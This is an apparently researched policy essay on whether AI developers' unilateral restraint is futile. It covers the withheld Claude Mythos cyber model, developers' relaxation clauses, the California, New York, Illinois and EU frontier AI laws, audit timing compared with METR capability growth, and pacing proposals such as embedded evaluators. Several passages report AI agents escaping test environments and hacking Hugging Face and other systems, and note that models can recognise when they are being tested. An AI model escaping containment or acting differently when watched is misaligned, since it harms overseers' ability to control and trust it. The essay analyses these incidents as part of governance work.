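Developers have sometimes withheld a model because they thought it dangerous, and these cases offer a rough test of whether restraint by one company is futile. In an early case, OpenAI was reluctant to release its text generator GPT-2 in full in 2019. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, now calls this "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of gradual release. The case shows that a company can be cautious about a harmless model, which is a separate problem from whether restraint is futile.

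#### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

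Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for such dangers, expected other companies to release models as capable as Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about three weeks later, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found it comparable to Mythos Preview in cyber abilities. Willison (2026) noted the result on his blog on 30 April and pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available.

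The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, though the network had no active defences. In mid-May the institute reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos had outperformed GPT-5.5 and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed, according to Kumail Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

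OpenAI copied Anthropic's restriction only in part, if at all. It released GPT-5.5 broadly but limited access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version, according to SoftwareReviews' *GPT-5.5-Cyber*. OpenAI already had a programme that gave selected security companies access to such models when Anthropic made its announcement, so Anthropic's example may have made little difference. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber rivalled Mythos by late June.

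Anthropic relaxed its own restriction in stages. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, while Mythos 5, a version without this arrangement, remained restricted. In October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals through three tiers of access.

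The case strongly supports the premise that rivals are close behind, but it gives much less support to the conclusion that holding back is futile, because some benefits of a short delay are permanent. For example, maintainers repaired a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and that repair still protects users now that other companies have similar models. But three weeks was probably too short to repair thousands of flaws. In April, Anthropic was still keeping the details of many secret because nobody had fixed them.

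Anthropic also kept its influence. It briefed American officials on the model, and its valuation reached $800 billion that month, about the same as OpenAI's, according to Desmarais (2026) in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. However, Anthropic restricted a release without pausing development, so it gave up much less than a company that stopped training would. Graham also told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make the model generally available. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* accepts that the caution may have been justified but finds "elements of a publicity stunt" in it.

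#### The internal model in the August Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes another unreleased model, Model 2. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic intended it only for internal use. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. On a broader measure of ability, Model 2 was only about a month ahead.

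Mowshowitz can only guess why Anthropic limited the model to its own staff. It may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors. The last would be as much a commercial reason as a safety one. There is also no public date on which a rival caught up, because outsiders cannot run their own comparisons.

Keeping Model 2 internal prevents customers from misusing it, but Anthropic can still use it to build stronger models. If the main danger is AI that speeds up AI research, keeping the model internal is hardly restraint, and it could even widen Anthropic's lead.

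None of these cases shows what would happen if a leading company stopped development for a long time. OpenAI's pause in training last summer was mostly brief, and Anthropic's halt to general releases is too recent to show how competitors will respond.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that every developer can make the same argument. Suppose two companies each believe that their own model carries a 4 percent risk and the other's carries 6 percent. Each calculates, as in the worked example, that pausing would raise the total risk from 5 to 5.2 percent, so neither pauses. If both models in fact carry a 4 percent risk, the total is 4 percent, and a pause by either company would have lowered it to 3.6 percent. Each company chose the more dangerous option because it wrongly believed it was more careful than the other.

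Defenders of the claim that restraint by one company is futile can reply that the claim may be true for every company that makes it. If every company would continue whatever the others did, each is right to say that it cannot stop the race alone, and the remedy is a rule that covers them all. This reply works for the premises that rivals will continue and are close behind, but not for the premise that rivals are less careful, because the companies cannot all be more careful than their rivals.

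Critics also object that the company has a conflict of interest. It estimates its rivals' carelessness, the lead it would lose and the value of its own influence, and it stands to earn a great deal if the answer is to continue. Even honest estimates can be biased, and when one percentage point can reverse the result, a little optimism about the company's own safeguards is enough to change the answer.

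Companies can fairly say that only they have the information to judge how they compare with their rivals, which is a reason to share it with an outside evaluator. The evaluator could at least check whether a company used the same standards for its rivals as for itself. Anthropic must explain such comparisons in its risk reports, which partly serves the same purpose.

A third objection is that rivals and governments have more reason to believe a leading company that pauses, giving up revenue because it thinks its model is dangerous, than one that only issues a warning. In the worked example, a pause that cuts the company's chance of being first to 20 percent raises the total risk to 5.2 percent. If the pause also persuades the rival to be more careful, and this lowers the rival's own risk from 6 to 5.5 percent, the total falls to 4.8 percent. The argument for futility holds only if the pause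 prompts no such response.

Racing also sends a signal, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it makes opponents more likely to race. The paper rejects the common view that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. If a company's speed is one reason its rivals are fast, it cannot treat their speed as beyond its control.

Karnofsky replied most directly when he defended Anthropic's new policy in February 2026. He expected that a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist in the political climate of the time and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thought that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that falls behind may become less persuasive.

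The political climate may have changed within the year. Fudenberg and Koh report that when Amodei called for slower development in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. Altman then told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). But by 30 November, OpenAI was calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in *People must remain in control of the future*, which also proposed shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence. The rivals' quick public agreement is some evidence that one company's signals can influence others, but agreeing is much easier than slowing down.

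### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise that runs counter to the futility argument. It was worried about a race that left no time for safety, so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

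The promise covers the case where the rival is careful, so the futility argument fails. Suppose the risk is 4 percent if a company's own model comes first and 3 percent if its rival's does, and each has a 50 percent chance of being first. The total risk is 3.5 percent if they race and 3 percent if the company drops out. The company's staff and computers could then help the rival lower the risk further.

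Removing a competitor may also make the race less intense. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since fewer teams usually means less danger. In Gan's model, three racing companies put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, while two put in 11 percent. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent with three companies and 53 percent with two. The two-company result is slightly better than when one of three companies almost stops its research but remains a competitor. The model leaves out other effects of a merger, such as the concentration of power.

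The Charter also contains an early form of the argument for staying in the race. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. The two passages are compatible if OpenAI leads until a careful project overtakes it, and OpenAI then steps aside. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough. Anthropic is arguably a candidate, since it scored higher than OpenAI in the July 2026 safety index, but OpenAI could easily disagree about Anthropic's values or chances.

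The principles that Altman published in April 2026 do not include the promise. He expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could involve a delay, but it does not require OpenAI to give up its own project or help a competitor finish first.

Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That is a reasonable reading, though leaving a promise out of a new document is not quite the same as withdrawing it, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. The new principles commit OpenAI to being transparent about "when, how, and why" the principles change, but Altman does not mention the old promise.

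## Whether governments act in time, and what their laws require

Developers' safety plans leave governments with three jobs that no single company can do. The first is to make every developer adopt safeguards, which Google DeepMind's plan against misuse and Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations both depend on. The second is to help protect model weights against hostile states, since Anthropic does not think it can do that alone. The third is to decide which safety arguments are good enough. Under its matching commitments, Anthropic decides for itself whether a competitor has shown that catastrophic risk is contained, and the competitor may disagree.

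California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that do part of the first job but much less of the other two.

### The laws and their dates

| Law | Dates | Main duties of large developers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
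| European Union, AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks; submit to evaluation by the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
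| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly audit by an independent outsider | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

*California SB 53* (2025) supplied much of the wording for the other two state laws. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades human control.

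All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the definitions materially identical.

The laws apply to a developer if people in the three states can use its models, so they cover "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Collecting a fine from a company with no American staff or assets would be harder. The revenue limit spares small developers, although California's legislature acknowledged that their models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that the state might then need another law.

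The computing threshold may leave out some of the models that matter most. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A single model above the threshold would still make Anthropic a frontier developer, but California's duties to publish a framework and report on new releases cover only the models above it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definition.

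None of the three states sets a minimum level of safety. A developer must describe its approach to capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and other subjects, and then follow that approach. A company could set high thresholds, adopt weak safeguards and still comply. The laws can therefore make more rivals publish frameworks without making the frameworks comparable. They also do not oblige any government to help companies protect their weights.

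### Whether a law can stop a release

SB 53 does not let California block a model. If a developer breaks the rules, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A developer may also publish its report on a new model on the day of release, so officials may have no warning.

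New York uses the same approach with higher fines for repeat offenders. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules, for example on what developers must report after an incident. Such rules could make the law stricter without another vote, but requiring more reporting would not let the office block a model.

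Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the engrossed text, an official version from before the governor signed it. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company can file one however dangerous its model is. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

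Of these laws, only the European Union's can keep a dangerous model off the market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. A developer could still sell a restricted model elsewhere and might keep using it for its own research.

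The Commission's first major case will probably involve models that escaped during testing. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI's models did so in July, so about five months will have passed before any formal investigation begins. Some lawyers also argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing.

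#### What an Illinois auditor will judge

Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits. The auditors will report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. They must also explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. They will not decide whether a model is safe enough, so if a framework permits a high level of risk, an auditor could truthfully find that the developer followed it.

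The audits could still reveal a lot, because auditors will see unredacted versions of published documents and any other material they reasonably need. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. However, it can restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on its premises.

Good auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins point out that traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. A few specialist organisations might have to audit the whole industry.

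### Where federal legislation stands

Congress has not passed a law that could bind every American developer to one standard, and the federal government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain frontier models 30 days before release. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, and the final order expressly rejects mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer that declines to take part can therefore still release its model.

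Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its requirements for frontier models are the most important provisions for many developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For three years, the act would also override state laws on the development of AI models. Roll Call (2026) reports that Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the bill. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

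In September, Senate negotiators considered a much stronger measure. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The negotiators were Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

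This bill would have given officials a real say in whether a developer's safety argument was good enough. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that there was little consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month, and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

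A federal law could also leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now. The Senate plan, like the House draft, would override state AI laws. If Congress kept that provision but weakened the rest, developers would face little federal oversight and no longer be bound by the state laws. A safety plan that relies on governments to act therefore depends on what their laws require as well as when they pass them.

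### How the laws compare with the pace of AI

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled human, and counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. The growth over any period is then:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

About 18 months, or five doublings, separate the signing of the Illinois law in July 2026 from the earliest audits in January 2028. If the rate holds, models will by then complete tasks about 32 times as long as they could at the signing. METR found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, less than one working week, in November 2026. At the same rate, that limit would reach roughly ten working weeks by January 2028, 14 months later.

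The other laws also took a long time:

| Period | Length | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | about 10 times |
| RAISE Act, from passage by the legislature to taking effect | 18 to 19 months | about 35 times |
| SB 315, from signature to the earliest audits | 18 months | about 32 times |
| SB 315, from signature to the end of the first audit year | 30 months | about 320 times |

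The last row matters because the engrossed Illinois bill requires developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028 but sets no deadline for the first report. A company must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report, but it might not receive the first one until late in 2028.

The scenario Gan borrows also lasts eighteen months, and it ends with AI that surpasses human scientists. If events followed that scenario from the day the governor signed the Illinois bill, AI would surpass human scientists at about the time the audits start.

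These comparisons are limited because METR mostly uses software tasks, and a model that can complete tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. A biological attack, for example, also requires materials and laboratory skill. The growth rate may also change. If task length doubled every 7.2 months instead, it would grow less than sixfold between the signature and the earliest audits.

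A law can also affect companies before it takes effect. Latham & Watkins advises developers to look for auditors now, and developers that already comply with Californian law have much of the necessary paperwork. A duty to follow a framework applies to new models too, so it does not become obsolete when models improve.

Still, the framework can become outdated. SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year, and at METR's rate the length of tasks its models can complete would grow tenfold between reviews. By the next review, models could be far past a threshold that had looked distant. Developers can update their frameworks more often, but the law doesn't require them to.

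### How the laws affect competitor clauses

California's SB 53 does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer making this marginal-risk argument can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot. The Illinois bill uses the same wording.

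This prevents a developer from using the exception to exclude a danger merely because a competitor's model is equally helpful. There may be a loophole, since someone could post the rival model's instructions on an ordinary website, which would then be a public source other than a model. The exception also covers only information, so it would not excuse a model that carries out a cyberattack itself, even if many rival models can do the same.

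But the definition determines only which risks a framework must address, not how much of them a developer may accept. A company could therefore write in its framework that it will accept more risk when a rival is careless, and SB 53 would require it to follow that rule like any other.

Three duties in SB 53 largely determine whether a company breaks the law by relaxing its safeguards. The company must comply with its own framework. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

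Applied to relaxation clauses, these duties probably work as follows:

| What the developer does | Likely result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Uses a clause in its legal framework and meets the conditions | No breach |
| Uses such a clause without meeting the conditions | Breach of its own framework |
| Adds a new clause to its legal framework | Allowed, if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days |
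| Uses a clause in a separate, voluntary policy | No breach in itself, if it still follows its legal framework |
| Relaxes its safeguards but still advertises the old ones | Probably a false or misleading statement |

A relaxation clause would thus be stricter in the legal framework than in a voluntary policy, where its conditions may have no legal force. If OpenAI put its clause in the legal framework, the duty to "rigorously confirm" a rival's carelessness would become enforceable, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor could ask to see the evidence.

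The rule on false statements is useful because it also covers what a company writes outside its legal framework. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards and announced that they were still more protective than a rival's, it would need reasonable grounds for the claim, because it would be describing how it managed catastrophic risk. The rule is less useful for checking claims about the rival, since it covers only risk from the developer's own models.

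#### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers safety mitigations, such as protection against misuse, in Commitment 5 and security mitigations, such as protection of weights against theft, in Commitment 6. Williams and colleagues think Commitment 6 allows the comparison with open models, but they are less sure that Commitment 5 does.

Even the permission for security covers only open models, which makes it narrower than the developers' clauses. OpenAI's clause can also apply when a rival keeps its weights secret but has weak safeguards, and Google DeepMind may lower its recommended security because public models of similar capability have weaker security. A company that relied on either clause in Europe would need a different justification.

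OpenAI will not consider a six-monthly update to a model's safety report necessary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", another comparison set out in an appendix to the code. This may save OpenAI some reporting, but it does not allow the company to remove a safeguard.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's relaxation clause appears in its Preparedness Framework but not in its Frontier Governance Framework, which the company wrote to meet the Californian law and the European code. The two documents differ in other ways too:

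| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
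| Levels | High and Critical | Three tiers, still provisional for some dangers |
| Relaxation clause | Yes | No |

OpenAI writes in the newer framework that if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, it will not deploy the model until further measures "sufficiently minimize risk".

The missing clause matters in biology, where Tier 2 in the newer framework uses almost the same test as High in the older one, including the 2021 baseline. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards on a model at that level because of a rival, the newer framework would still require it to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

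OpenAI would have considerable freedom in making that judgement. The newer framework does not list specific protections against biological misuse or put a number on acceptable risk, so dropping the identity checks in the earlier example would not break any specific promise in it. OpenAI would have to document why it considered the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail, but it does not promise to publish this document in full. The duty to publish changes within 30 days would not apply, because the text of the framework would stay the same.

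Rivals could also indirectly affect decisions under the newer framework. OpenAI's risk assessments may draw on "insights from other deployed models", which could include competitors' models. For cyberattacks, a model reaches Tier 2 if it greatly helps small organisations by removing "existing bottlenecks". If a rival's unguarded model had already removed those bottlenecks, OpenAI might conclude that its own model did not reach the tier. The wording allows this reading, though OpenAI may not intend it. For biology, the 2021 baseline rules it out.

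A regulator might also argue that the Preparedness Framework has legal force. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, which describes both the Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's newer document. OpenAI writes that the two together describe its practices, and the newer one refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. But OpenAI clearly designates the newer document as its framework under Californian law, and it says the Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond the legal requirements. A court could reasonably accept that division.

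In Europe, the newer document is only the public summary of OpenAI's safety and security framework. The full version could include comparisons with rivals that the summary omits, so the clause's absence is weaker evidence about OpenAI's European commitments than about its Californian ones.

Anthropic also separates its legal obligations from its voluntary commitments. Its matching commitments are in the Responsible Scaling Policy, while its Frontier Compliance Framework addresses Californian law. If Anthropic broke a promise to delay a model, it would not automatically breach its legal duty to follow the framework, unless the framework contained the same promise. A company that separates the two can make ambitious voluntary promises without risking a fine for each one it breaks, but some of the promises most relevant to a race may then be the hardest to enforce.

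### What developers ask of lawmakers

Companies that rely on regulation can also influence how strict it is and when it arrives. Anthropic now publicly supports much stronger rules than those in the state laws. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient" and that governments should be able to block or deter dangerous releases. It also calls for at least one independent evaluator for every frontier developer and fines tied to worldwide revenue.

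Anthropic proposes rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. These would cover many models that current laws may miss. But the rules would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. A smaller company could still release a dangerous downloadable model, and other developers' misuse safeguards help least in that case.

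Anthropic also opposes a federal law that overrides state rules unless it is at least as strong as its own proposal. OpenAI has likewise asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, and both companies publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third‑party audits of frontier AI*.

A company can support a bill and still try to soften it. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. The changes clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Clearer audit rules could make the law work better, and Anthropic's interest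 in them doesn't prove that it wanted the delay. Whoever asked for it, the extra year is long enough for the length of tasks AI can complete to grow tenfold at METR's rate.

New York's law also became weaker before it was final. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended text in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act has lower fines than earlier drafts and lacks their outside audits and whistleblower protections. If New York had kept the audits, they might have started before those in Illinois.

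Trade groups have opposed such laws more openly than the leading developers have. Particle News reports that they criticised the Illinois bill over legal liability, unclear standards and effects on open-source work. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a Forbes estimate of $150 million for the wider lobbying fight over state AI laws. Safety-minded donors paid for part of that by funding a group that supports state laws because it expects states to act faster than Congress. The total therefore does not measure the industry's spending against regulation.

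Public statements are also incomplete evidence of what a company wants, because it can endorse a law in general and bargain over the details in private. Whether it supports provisions that would soon restrict its own releases is better evidence. Anthropic's call for a power to block models partly meets that test, but the company also suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter approach and strengthen it as AI advances. That would probably take at least two rounds of lawmaking or regulation, and in Illinois a single round takes 18 months from signature to the first possible audit.

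## Agreements meant to replace the assumptions

A developer that cannot count on its rivals can seek an agreement that binds them and itself to the same terms. Somebody must then check that every party complies. In 2026, frontier developers, their employees and several governments proposed such agreements. Most were meant to allow **pacing**, which means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

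### The employees' letter

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 people have signed. The signatories warn that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

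The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would require. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a person could sign and still oppose a slowdown this year. The request depends on government action, but one signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

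Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter from their official accounts, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). OpenAI said the world might at some point have to control the pace of AI, and that it hoped to join work led by the US government on ways to do so. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition the same day, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter.

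### Amodei's three steps

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for an actual slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

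He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can, so he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

| Step | Who must act | What they have promised or done | What happens to the premises |
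|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer | Anthropic committed to this alone and began in October | Inspection could replace trust in rivals' safeguards, but governments may have to make rivals accept it |
| Coordination within democracies | Developers, with government support for some agreements | Several chief executives support the idea | Common standards replace the hope that rivals will follow, but the reliance on governments remains |
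| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies, together with authoritarian states | The United States and China have taken first steps on reporting incidents | The plan relies almost entirely on governments |

Amodei keeps a weak form of the premise that restraint by one company is futile. He wants developers to coordinate partly so that they can do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company acting alone would lose too much of that advantage. His first step does not depend on rivals, but it also slows development the least, because evaluators can watch a company without delaying its models.

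### What embedded evaluators can check

An **embedded evaluator** is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access to a developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. They can therefore check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which is very difficult for someone who only tests the finished product.

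Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of finished models miss serious risks. A model may cause harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo points out that a test of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident is a good example of a risk that tests of finished models miss.

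Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require some redactions, as it could in METR's earlier review.

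Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Other financial ties may be harder to avoid. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should be able to see, or how they should report it.

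METR's work at Anthropic gives the company no evidence about its rivals' safeguards, so it helps with the matching commitments only if rivals also let evaluators in.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. David Karpf, a critic of technology companies, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. METR cannot fine Anthropic or stop it from training a model.

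Publicity can still put pressure on companies and governments. In November METR reported that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that a report on Anthropic's acceleration had raised fears of an AI catastrophe to a new high. California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies the same month. The report may have helped prompt these proposals, although concern had been growing since the summer.

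### Endorsements and commitments

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's first essay the day he published it, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) calls the leaders' statements "new commitments", but agreeing in general to pacing does not settle how much to slow down, when to start or who will check.

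OpenAI has said the most of the three, but its promise at the UN to slow down fits poorly with its later call to keep building smarter AI. OpenAI paused training before the essay, so the pause is not evidence that it followed Anthropic's example.

Two months before Amodei's essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a body that could coordinate a slowdown. His support is consistent with that proposal, but the proposal also leaves it to the US government to act first. Elon Musk's support is harder to reconcile with xAI's weak safety record.

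The clearest commitment that all three companies have made since the essay is a voluntary agreement with President Trump.

### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. The agreement thus includes Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang, who had both objected to calls for a slowdown.

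The companies agreed to four layers of protection for frontier models: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that it creates no legally binding rules. A company that ignored the accord might be embarrassed, but it could not be fined under the accord itself.

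*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since independent audits are more than self-policing. But the companies promised only to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company could perhaps keep that promise by hiring a firm to test each finished model, which is much less demanding than Amodei's employee-like access.

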